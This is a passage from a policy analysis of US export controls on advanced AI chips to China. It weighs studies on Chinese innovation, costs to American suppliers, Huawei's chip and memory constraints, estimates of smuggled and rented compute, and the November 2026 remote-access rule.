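Even if a blacklisted firm keeps up its research, it may become much smaller. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used accounts from 2012 to 2024 for private and publicly traded companies. They estimate that blacklisting reduces revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, without making bankruptcy noticeably more likely. These figures would overstate the damage if firms moved their business to new companies that were not blacklisted, which they could not observe.

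### Why the results differ

| Study | Restriction | Chinese firms studied | Patents | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 China Rule | Importers of controlled products | Up 41.3% | Up 49.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 China Rule | Suppliers of controlled products | Related patents up 361% | No significant change |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Entity List | Blacklisted stock-market firms, 2017–2022 | Up | Up |
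| Hu and co-authors | Entity List | Blacklisted firms, 2013–2022 | Little or no change | Up relative to firm size |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | Blacklisted stock-market firms, 2015–2022 | Not studied | No significant change |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Firms blacklisted 2013–2019 | Down 9.9% | Not studied |

A control on a product affects many buyers, so a Chinese company that develops a substitute can hope to sell it to all of them. If the US government blacklists a single buyer, other Chinese firms can still import the American product, and the market for a substitute is smaller. This would explain why the increases under the China Rule were so large. Some Entity List cases are closer to a product control. Huawei, for example, bought so much that its loss of American suppliers alone created a big market for substitutes.

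The firms also lost different things. An importer that can no longer buy a component still has its engineers and a strong reason to have them work on a replacement. A firm that loses its American co-inventors has fewer people with the necessary knowledge. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that both effects occur under the same policy, because blacklisted firms with American partners cut back while those without them did not. Losing partners may matter less over time. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), which traces scientific terms in Chinese patents to the countries whose researchers used them in papers, describes a shift towards China's own science.

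Comparing blacklisted firms with others can also miss part of the response, because most of the blacklistings happened after 2018, when Beijing was already supporting both groups. Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge that the trade war may have changed research at both kinds of firm in the same direction.

Effects on unlisted firms could bias the results in either direction. Liu, Ruan and Zheng report that unlisted Chinese firms produced more innovation after the blacklisting of companies that imported the same American goods. If firms like these are in the comparison group, blacklisted firms will seem to fall behind even when their patenting has not declined. Cao and colleagues, however, found slightly less patenting among unlisted firms that worked in the same technologies as the blacklisted ones. In that case, the true loss would be greater than their estimate of 9.9 percent.

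Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention, because a company applies for one when it expects to have a market worth protecting. According to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), American applications for patents in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in fields that US restrictions affected, compared with other fields. Presumably American companies applied for fewer patents because they expected to sell less in China, not because their engineers had stopped inventing. Chinese companies may have had similar reasons to apply for more patents at home once foreign rivals withdrew.

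China had a patenting boom in the years after the 2007 rule, which raises another doubt. Hayakawa and Yang note that makers of telecoms equipment and computers led the boom and were more inclined than other industries to use patents strategically. The largest group of products under the China Rule was electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, while the dropped products were mostly other machinery and instruments. Some of the 41 percent could therefore reflect a boom in electronics that would have happened anyway. Liu and colleagues partly dealt with this by matching firms on industry as well as size and earlier research, and they still found a rise in patents.

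### What the studies leave out about advanced chips

None of these studies measures whether Chinese AI chips have improved because of the controls introduced since 2022. The data on the China Rule end in 2013. Cao and colleagues used a patent database from spring 2022, and Hayakawa and Yang's accounts stop at the end of 2022, less than three months after the October rules. Albertson and colleagues have figures up to 2024, but these cover the size and financial health of firms on the Entity List, not their technology.

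Newer data alone would not solve the problem. The 2022 rules apply to all of China, so no Chinese makers of advanced chips were left unaffected to serve as a comparison group. Researchers could compare chipmakers with firms in another industry or chipmakers in another country, but those firms would differ in many other ways, including how much money Beijing gave them.

Averages are also a poor guide to an industry dominated by a few companies. When Cao and colleagues calculate a typical percentage change, a huge company counts for little more than a small one with a few patents a year. China's supply of AI chips depends heavily on Huawei and SMIC. If those two succeeded while most blacklisted firms cut their research, the average effect would be negative, but the controls could still have backfired. A positive average effect would not prove that the controls backfired either, because thousands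 of additional patents would not help China much if its factories could not produce advanced chips in large numbers.

Evidence from the 2007 rule therefore supports only cautious conclusions about AI chips. It makes it more plausible that Chinese firms are responding to today's controls with more research, particularly suppliers that hope to replace American products. But it gives little indication of how soon that research will produce a competitive chip. Lost imports reduce China's computing power immediately, while a patent may take years to affect production, if it ever does.

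### The cost to American companies

Export controls also take customers away from the companies whose technology they are meant to protect. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had put on the Entity List or similar lists between 2010 and 2022. About twenty days after the announcement, the suppliers' shares had fallen 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would have predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of $130 billion.

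That total is investors' estimate of lost future profits, not lost sales. The companies' accounts suggest the investors were right to expect harm. Compared with similar exporters to China, the suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment all fell, and banks became less willing to lend to them. Their capital spending, such as on buildings and equipment, did not fall significantly.

The suppliers lost more business than the rules required. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a short account by the same researchers, reports that suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that were not on any list, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. The suppliers may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass the goods on to a blacklisted one, or that Washington would blacklist the unlisted customer next. Three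 years later, the suppliers had not found replacement customers in the United States or in allied countries.

Their Chinese customers had an easier time. Crosignani and colleagues found that blacklisted firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign companies that the American rules did not cover, including ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. The Netherlands restricted ASML's sales only several years later, under American pressure. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) used trade statistics to show that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore increased after the United States restricted sales to China. In these cases the US lost sales without fully denying China the technology.

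Controls can also hurt an exporter's other business. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, examines Washington's 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected American firms then exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so these costs now affect more trade.

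If these losses reduce research, they are part of the case that the controls backfire, at least for anyone who judges them by American technological leadership. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, models what American chipmakers would lose under stricter controls. It argues that such losses would reduce research and recommends keeping controls to a minimum. Its estimates depend on the assumption that lower revenue leads to less research.

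CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the research spending, patents and earnings calls of 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries since 2017. It found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. This is consistent with the $130 billion loss in market value, since a company can lose value and still protect its research budget, particularly if demand elsewhere is growing. Many of these firms were also benefiting from the AI boom, which could have hidden any harm from the controls.

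Smaller suppliers may have fared worse. Liu, Ruan and Zheng studied 160 American companies that had supplied blacklisted Chinese firms, a broader group than the 30 industry leaders, and report that both their innovation and their financial performance declined. The financial cost to American suppliers is well documented, but the evidence on whether it has weakened American chip research is thin and mixed.

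### China's rare-earth limits in 2010

China's own export limits have encouraged innovation abroad. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands, China cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and many other products. According to Albertson and colleagues, Alfaro and co-authors (2025) found that innovation and exports then surged outside China in industries that depend on these metals. The cuts also encouraged new sources of supply.

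The affected firms were in many countries, so Chinese industrial policy cannot explain their response. Like the 2007 China Rule, the restriction covered a product rather than a list of companies, so every user had a reason to look for an alternative. A manufacturer short of rare earths could redesign its product to use less of them or buy from a new mine. Chinese AI developers can similarly write software that needs fewer chips, but controls on chipmaking machines make it harder to establish a new source of chips.

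## How much of the lost computing power domestic chips have replaced

Chinese chipmakers can capture most of their home market while replacing little of the computing power it has lost. Suppose a country buys 100 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones a year, and a ban cuts the foreign chips to 5. If domestic makers double their output to 20, their market share rises from 9 to 80 percent, but the country's total supply falls from 110 chips a year to 25.

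Chinese chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, it would be only 6 percent. On the central estimates, the average Huawei chip is worth about 0.6 of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9.

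McGuire (2025) reached a similar result in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire supports the controls but made assumptions that favor Huawei. Even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, more than Epoch AI now expects, it would produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei will find part of this output hard to repeat because about 510,000 of its 1.5 million chips contain foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the United States restricted it, or smuggled in afterwards. By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's figures, those chips provide two-fifths of Huawei's computing power for the year. Another 750,000 use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, and only about 240,000 use fast memory made in China.

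### Transistors, yield and memory

A chip's computing power depends heavily on how many transistors, or tiny switches, fit on it. Factories print them with light, and the finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet machines, which ASML cannot sell to China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints its finest layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects it to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

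Huawei could compensate with larger dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. But a larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so the yield, or share of dies that work, falls quickly with size. A simple model is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the die's area. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those chips work, the same defect rate leaves only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working.

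The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. Its successor, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in the illustration, that change would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent. With the smaller dies, however, the 950 does only about half as many calculations per second as an H100, and fewer than the 910C. SMIC's yields are not public, but *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of less than 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

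Memory is currently the tightest limit. Powerful AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. Before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

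The main domestic replacement comes from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. In October, only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E chips were usable, compared with about 70 percent at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). One of Reuters' sources said the chips performed more like the previous generation. Morgan Stanley estimated that CXMT began mass production in November with about 40 percent of its chips usable, according to *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). Output is still small. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume.

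If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Nvidia's advantage in computing power would be nearly 200 to 1 in 2026. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the gap in memory to fall to 11 times and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9 times, for a total advantage of about 100 to 1. More memory would therefore help Huawei a great deal, but its weaker processors would then limit its computing power.

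### Controls on chips and controls on what goes into them

The ban on finished chips directly reduces China's computing power, but it also helps Chinese suppliers by leaving buyers with few alternatives. The bans on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) make it harder for those suppliers to fill the orders, which limits how much of the lost computing power they can replace.

Prices suggest that supply is now the limit. Popa reports that Huawei and three other Chinese companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in September as memory became more expensive. The version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory now costs more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and has almost seven times the Ascend's rated processing power.

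The supply limits also have weaknesses. Chinese companies had time to stockpile HBM, and they bought 68 percent of the DUV machines sold worldwide in 2024, according to Korean industry estimates cited by Freedom Bunker. Chinese memory factories can therefore keep expanding for now without new imports. But the Japanese bank Nomura estimates that China makes only 1 to 2 percent of its own lithography equipment, compared with 50 to 60 percent of its etching machines. A bill before the US Congress would stop further DUV sales to China, and the Korean estimates suggest China's stock would then run out in about 2029.

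Captive demand is also helping to pay for new memory factories. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that CXMT's shares rose nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading in July and that ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company. CXMT would have attracted some of this money anyway because of a worldwide memory shortage. Still, if the controls eventually backfire, memory is a likely place for that to start, because CXMT can expand without EUV machines.

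Washington's rule of 16 November also tightened controls on foreign factories and packaging companies, The National Law Review reports. Nomura concluded that China's AI expansion now depends on its domestic supply of advanced processors and memory. Morgan Stanley cut its forecast of Chinese AI chip shipments in 2028 from 6.9 million to 6.6 million.

Because of these limits, if Washington allowed more chip sales while keeping the controls on equipment, imported Nvidia chips would mostly add to China's computing power instead of displacing Huawei's chips. Huawei can sell almost everything it makes. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028.

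### The net effect in 2026

To judge the controls by how much computing power China gets, we need to estimate how many Nvidia chips it would have bought without them. Suppose it would have bought 20 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Even if the controls caused all of Huawei's production, the net effect is

4.6 million − 0.88 million = 3.72 million

The controls would then have left China with 3.72 million fewer H100-equivalents in that year, so they are far from backfiring by this measure.

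The 20 percent is an assumption. McGuire reports that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. American demand has since grown enormously, and American cloud companies now spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. If computing power followed spending, China would get 12.5 percent of the combined total. Chinese companies spend less partly because they cannot get the chips, so that share probably understates what they would have bought. Their reported orders for more than two million H200s at the start of 2026 would come to about 9 percent of Nvidia's output, even though the H200 was far from Nvidia's best chip.

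The table below shows how the result changes with the assumption. The last column also includes other Chinese chipmakers, based on Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei provides 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power.

| Share of Nvidia's 2026 output China would have bought | Purchases without controls (millions of H100-equivalents) | Net effect, crediting all Huawei chips to the controls | Net effect, crediting all Chinese chips |
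|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.15 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| 10% | 2.30 | +1.42 | +1.20 |
| 20% | 4.60 | +3.72 | +3.50 |
| 25% | 5.75 | +4.87 | +4.65 |

The controls would have backfired in 2026 only if China would otherwise have bought less than about 5 percent of Nvidia's output. Beijing might have kept purchases that low to protect Huawei, but private companies' orders were much larger.

This calculation assumes that the controls stopped every Nvidia chip, but some still arrived. IDC counted 678,000 in the first half of the year. If the same number arrived in the second half and each was as powerful as an H100, China received 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If all Chinese chips are credited to the controls, the net effect would still be +2.1 million under the 20 percent assumption, but −0.2 million under the 10 percent assumption. China probably received far fewer than 1.4 million H100-equivalents,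 because IDC's count seems to include many cheap, weak products.

Crediting all of Huawei's chips to the controls overstates the controls' contribution to domestic production. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, before the October 2022 rules, and TSMC used to make its chips. Without any controls, Huawei could have kept using TSMC and bought foreign HBM freely, so it might have made more AI chips in 2026 than it did. In that case, the controls reduced China's supply of chips from Huawei as well as from Nvidia.

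H100-equivalents leave out memory, so they understate how useful Huawei's chips are for running finished models, where memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of about three Ascend 950s when running models and eight to ten when training them. Their specifications imply a ratio of about five. By Cunningham's ratios, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would count as about 1.5 million for running models but about 500,000 for training. Neither adjustment changes the result under the 20 percent assumption.

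Beijing caused part of the shortfall by keeping out most of the H200 chips that Washington had licensed. If it did this in response to the American controls, it made China's shortage worse for the time being. That response would count against the controls only if the protected market later helped Huawei grow enough to replace the missing chips.

### What could change by 2030

Nomura expects CXMT to expand from about 350,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month at the end of 2026 to roughly 600,000, probably by 2030. CXMT will also devote more of its wafers to HBM. Epoch AI tested an optimistic scenario in which all Chinese memory makers together reach 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That total is well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million. In this scenario, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year.

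| Millions of H100-equivalents a year | 2026 | 2028 | 2030, optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output | 23 | About 100 | About 100, if it stopped growing in 2028 |
| China's purchases without controls, at 20% | 4.6 | 20 | 20 |
| Huawei's output | 0.88 | About 1 | 12–18 |
| Net effect, crediting all Huawei chips to the controls | +3.7 | +19 | +2 to +8 |

The 2028 figure for Huawei assumes that the company uses only Chinese-made HBM, which may be too pessimistic. But even if all 6.6 million Chinese chips in Morgan Stanley's forecast were as powerful as an H100, the net effect that year would be about +13 million.

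By 2030 the result depends much more on the assumptions. In the optimistic scenario, the controls would increase China's annual supply if it would otherwise have bought less than 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's output, which is quite plausible. But Nvidia's output will probably keep growing after 2028, which would increase the number of chips China gives up. China would also have gone without about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2028 alone, so one year of extra supply would not make up for the earlier losses.

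Huawei's processors may improve faster than these estimates suggest. Huawei has brought forward its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months to early 2027, Inc. Russia reports. The chip's HBM, which Huawei designed, will be faster than the memory in Nvidia's B300. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that Huawei bonds whole memory wafers together, which requires very precise alignment and could reduce yield. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, should have faster memory than Nvidia's Rubin but less than half its processing power, and Nvidia will have released newer chips by then.

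Huawei is betting more on stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. This doesn't require EUV machines, and most of the bonding equipment is free of export controls. Huawei reports that partial stacking increased the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54 percent. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because both dies have to work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's illustration, about half of stacks of two phone dies would work, but less than 2 percent of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

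A Chinese EUV machine would remove the underlying limit on density. Chinese engineers are reportedly working on a prototype, but even one that produces the right light may be years from printing chips reliably in large numbers. Epoch AI doubts that China's own advanced lithography machines will be ready before 2030, and Nomura assumes in its forecasts that no EUV machine will reach mainland China by then.

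### Whether scarcity made Chinese models more efficient

Chinese developers could also make up for missing chips with models that need less computing power. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each piece of text passes through only a few of many specialised parts, so most of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) are inactive at any moment. A standard estimate of the calculations needed for the main stage of training is

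training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

where tokens are the short pieces of text from which a model learns. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion at a time. It learned from more than 35 trillion tokens, so Cunningham estimates that training took about 10²⁵ operations. A model of the same size with every parameter active would have needed 33 times as many. It would probably also have been more capable, so LongCat did not achieve a 33-fold saving for the same quality.

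Meituan said it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The chips' small memory was the main bottleneck, so Meituan's engineers divided the work among them in six ways. Cunningham considers the account technically feasible. It is good evidence that scarcity influenced how Meituan built the model, but weaker evidence that scarcity made the model better, since LongCat performs well below the leading systems.

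DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer ones. Cunningham concludes that these could handle most of the serving of DeepSeek's users and much of the later stages of training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for the expensive first stage of training V4. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

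There are reasons to doubt that the controls caused most of the efficiency gains. American researchers had published mixture-of-experts designs before 2022, and any developer saves money by using fewer chips. Developers also need chips to discover efficient methods. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of a project's total computing power, with much of the rest going to experiments. Qian says in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that shortages leave Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint.

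The effect would also have to be large, because Chinese developers would have 0.88 million new H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2026 instead of 4.6 million from Nvidia. They would need to get about five times as much out of each unit as they would have without the controls, or somewhat less counting the Nvidia chips they still import or rent abroad. But Chinese companies publish most of their best models, so American developers can copy their methods and apply them to far more hardware. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly 16 to 1.

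Despite that advantage, Chinese models are not far behind. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, they have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as an American one from the previous December.

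Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 reports that it ranked third on one widely used index soon after its release. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the best models at cyber tasks.

Critics of the controls emphasise how small the gap between US and Chinese models has become. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent on LiveBench, a collection of tests, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the firm credited Chinese researchers' growing expertise and their ability to adapt models to domestic hardware, and questioned whether the controls were useful. But the 3 percent gap is between scores of 81.1 and 83.4, and small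 differences near the top of a test can represent months of progress. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

Defenders of the export controls reply that with more chips, Chinese models would be even closer to American ones, or ahead. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in talent, data, algorithms and electricity, leaving computing power as the one important American advantage. Chinese developers may also have kept up partly through *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers, which American companies are now trying to stop. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months because of the export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

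## How controls are evaded, move computing abroad and draw retaliation

A ban on selling chips to China makes them scarcer there, and scarcity raises their price. In 2026 a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 on the world market and reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which cites the Financial Times. Leaving aside penalties and other costs, smuggling pays when

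s × price in China > price abroad

where *s* is the share of racks that arrive. At these prices *s* has to be only about 21 percent. Officials could seize three racks out of every four and the trade would still cover the cost of the hardware.

The high price of smuggled racks also limits how much smuggling can help China, because $2.8 million would buy more than four racks elsewhere. Renting chips abroad is cheaper. Under one proposal, Moonshot would have paid 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, a much smaller premium than the one on smuggled racks.

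### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's compute at the time, excluding chips rented abroad, and about 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI approached the total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine-tenths of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had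 imported. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In simplified form, the calculation is

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

Nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI's median guess is about 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Suppose 200,000 of the alleged chips arrived. The true total would be 250,000 if investigators had found 80 percent of the smuggling, and 2 million if they had found 10 percent. This uncertainty is a major reason the final range is so wide.

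In 2024, reporters found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in China, with orders ranging from dozens of chips to 2,000. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of sellers by plausible yearly sales per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for chips that bypass such sellers.

| Epoch AI's estimate, H100-equivalents through 2025 | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
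| From resale markets | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The two results agree fairly well, but they share some cases, so they are not fully independent and the combined interval may be too narrow. ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 for the same period. A single indictment can change such estimates substantially. The Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

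Enforcement can reduce the flow. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, 80,000 Hours reports. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries, and Chinese companies could still rent chips that stayed in Malaysia.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

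Until November 2026, American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy, as long as the hardware stayed outside China. Alibaba and ByteDance began moving training to Singapore and Malaysia after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. That year, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

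Much of the rented capacity is in the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calculates that three Johor sites hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents at such locations from January to October 2026.

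The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented chips abroad provide 24 percent of China's AI compute and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 percent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The institute puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, ServerNews reports, so each route supplies about a million. Before the new rule, the institute expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

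Other estimates of the rented share range from a fifth, in ChinaTalk's November model, to about 30 percent, from the advisory firm Hutong Research. The rented chips are disproportionately important because they are newer than most chips in China and sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that a third of the compute suited to training the most advanced models is rented.

### How much of the ban evasion cancels

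Smuggling chips and renting compute can cancel much of a ban's effect. But they are unlikely to leave Chinese companies with more compute than they would have bought without controls, since both are more expensive or more trouble than buying chips openly.

ChinaTalk's figures from April 2026 give a rough idea of the size of this offset. China had legally imported about 0.46 million H100-equivalents, smuggled in 0.45 million and rented 1.03 million, out of some 20 million sold worldwide. If China would have bought 20 percent of the world total without the controls, they stopped 3.54 million legal purchases, and smuggling and renting replaced 42 percent of those. If it would have bought only 10 percent, smuggling and renting replaced 96 percent. Both percentages are somewhat too high, since companies such as ByteDance would have rented some computing power abroad anyway to serve their foreign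 users.

A ban on a weak chip could backfire if it drives buyers to stronger ones. Before April 2025, Chinese companies had spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which Epoch AI counts as only 220,000 H100-equivalents. They paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent and bought an average of 44,000 a quarter over roughly five quarters. The US then blocked the H20 for about three months, and the Financial Times traced about $1 billion of smuggled chips, many of them powerful B200s, to that period. Epoch AI counts these as 44,000 H100-equivalents, at about $23,000 each. By these estimates, the smuggled chips provided as much computing power as an average quarter of H20 sales, at less than a third of the price.

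Smugglers would have sold some of those chips even without the H20 ban, and a count in H100-equivalents leaves out the H20's fast memory. But the H20 is a poor chip for training, and the ban also gave Alibaba and ByteDance a reason to rent better ones. The ban may therefore have increased China's training compute, even though the controls as a whole were still reducing it.

### The rule of November 2026

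The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the data centre will give a company based in China, or in another restricted country, more than the permitted compute, equal to about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies. If a data centre's operator refuses to give information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

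Chips that are already installed can also need authorisation if an operator later rents them to a large Chinese customer, according to The National Law Review. Some operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get authorisation. The department will decide case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the department has not said what it will consider.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported monthly. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or Entity List designations.

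ChinaTalk identifies two gaps. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one short-video company, probably ByteDance. A broad reading of the exemption could leave much of that business unaffected.

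Within days, Tencent warned that the next generation of its Hunyuan model might be delayed, and Alibaba warned that its long-term target for data centres might be cut. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance. Moonshot abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

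Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that a source told Reuters the rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. The rule may not be the only cause of any delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that the American crackdown on distillation would affect some Chinese developers more immediately.

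Suppliers went further than the law required, as they did when Commerce added their customers to the Entity List. Nvidia's distributors have reportedly refused to sell to anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese businesses. This caution makes the rule more effective for now, but it may fade if Commerce enforces the rule weakly.

### A closed loophole or lost leverage

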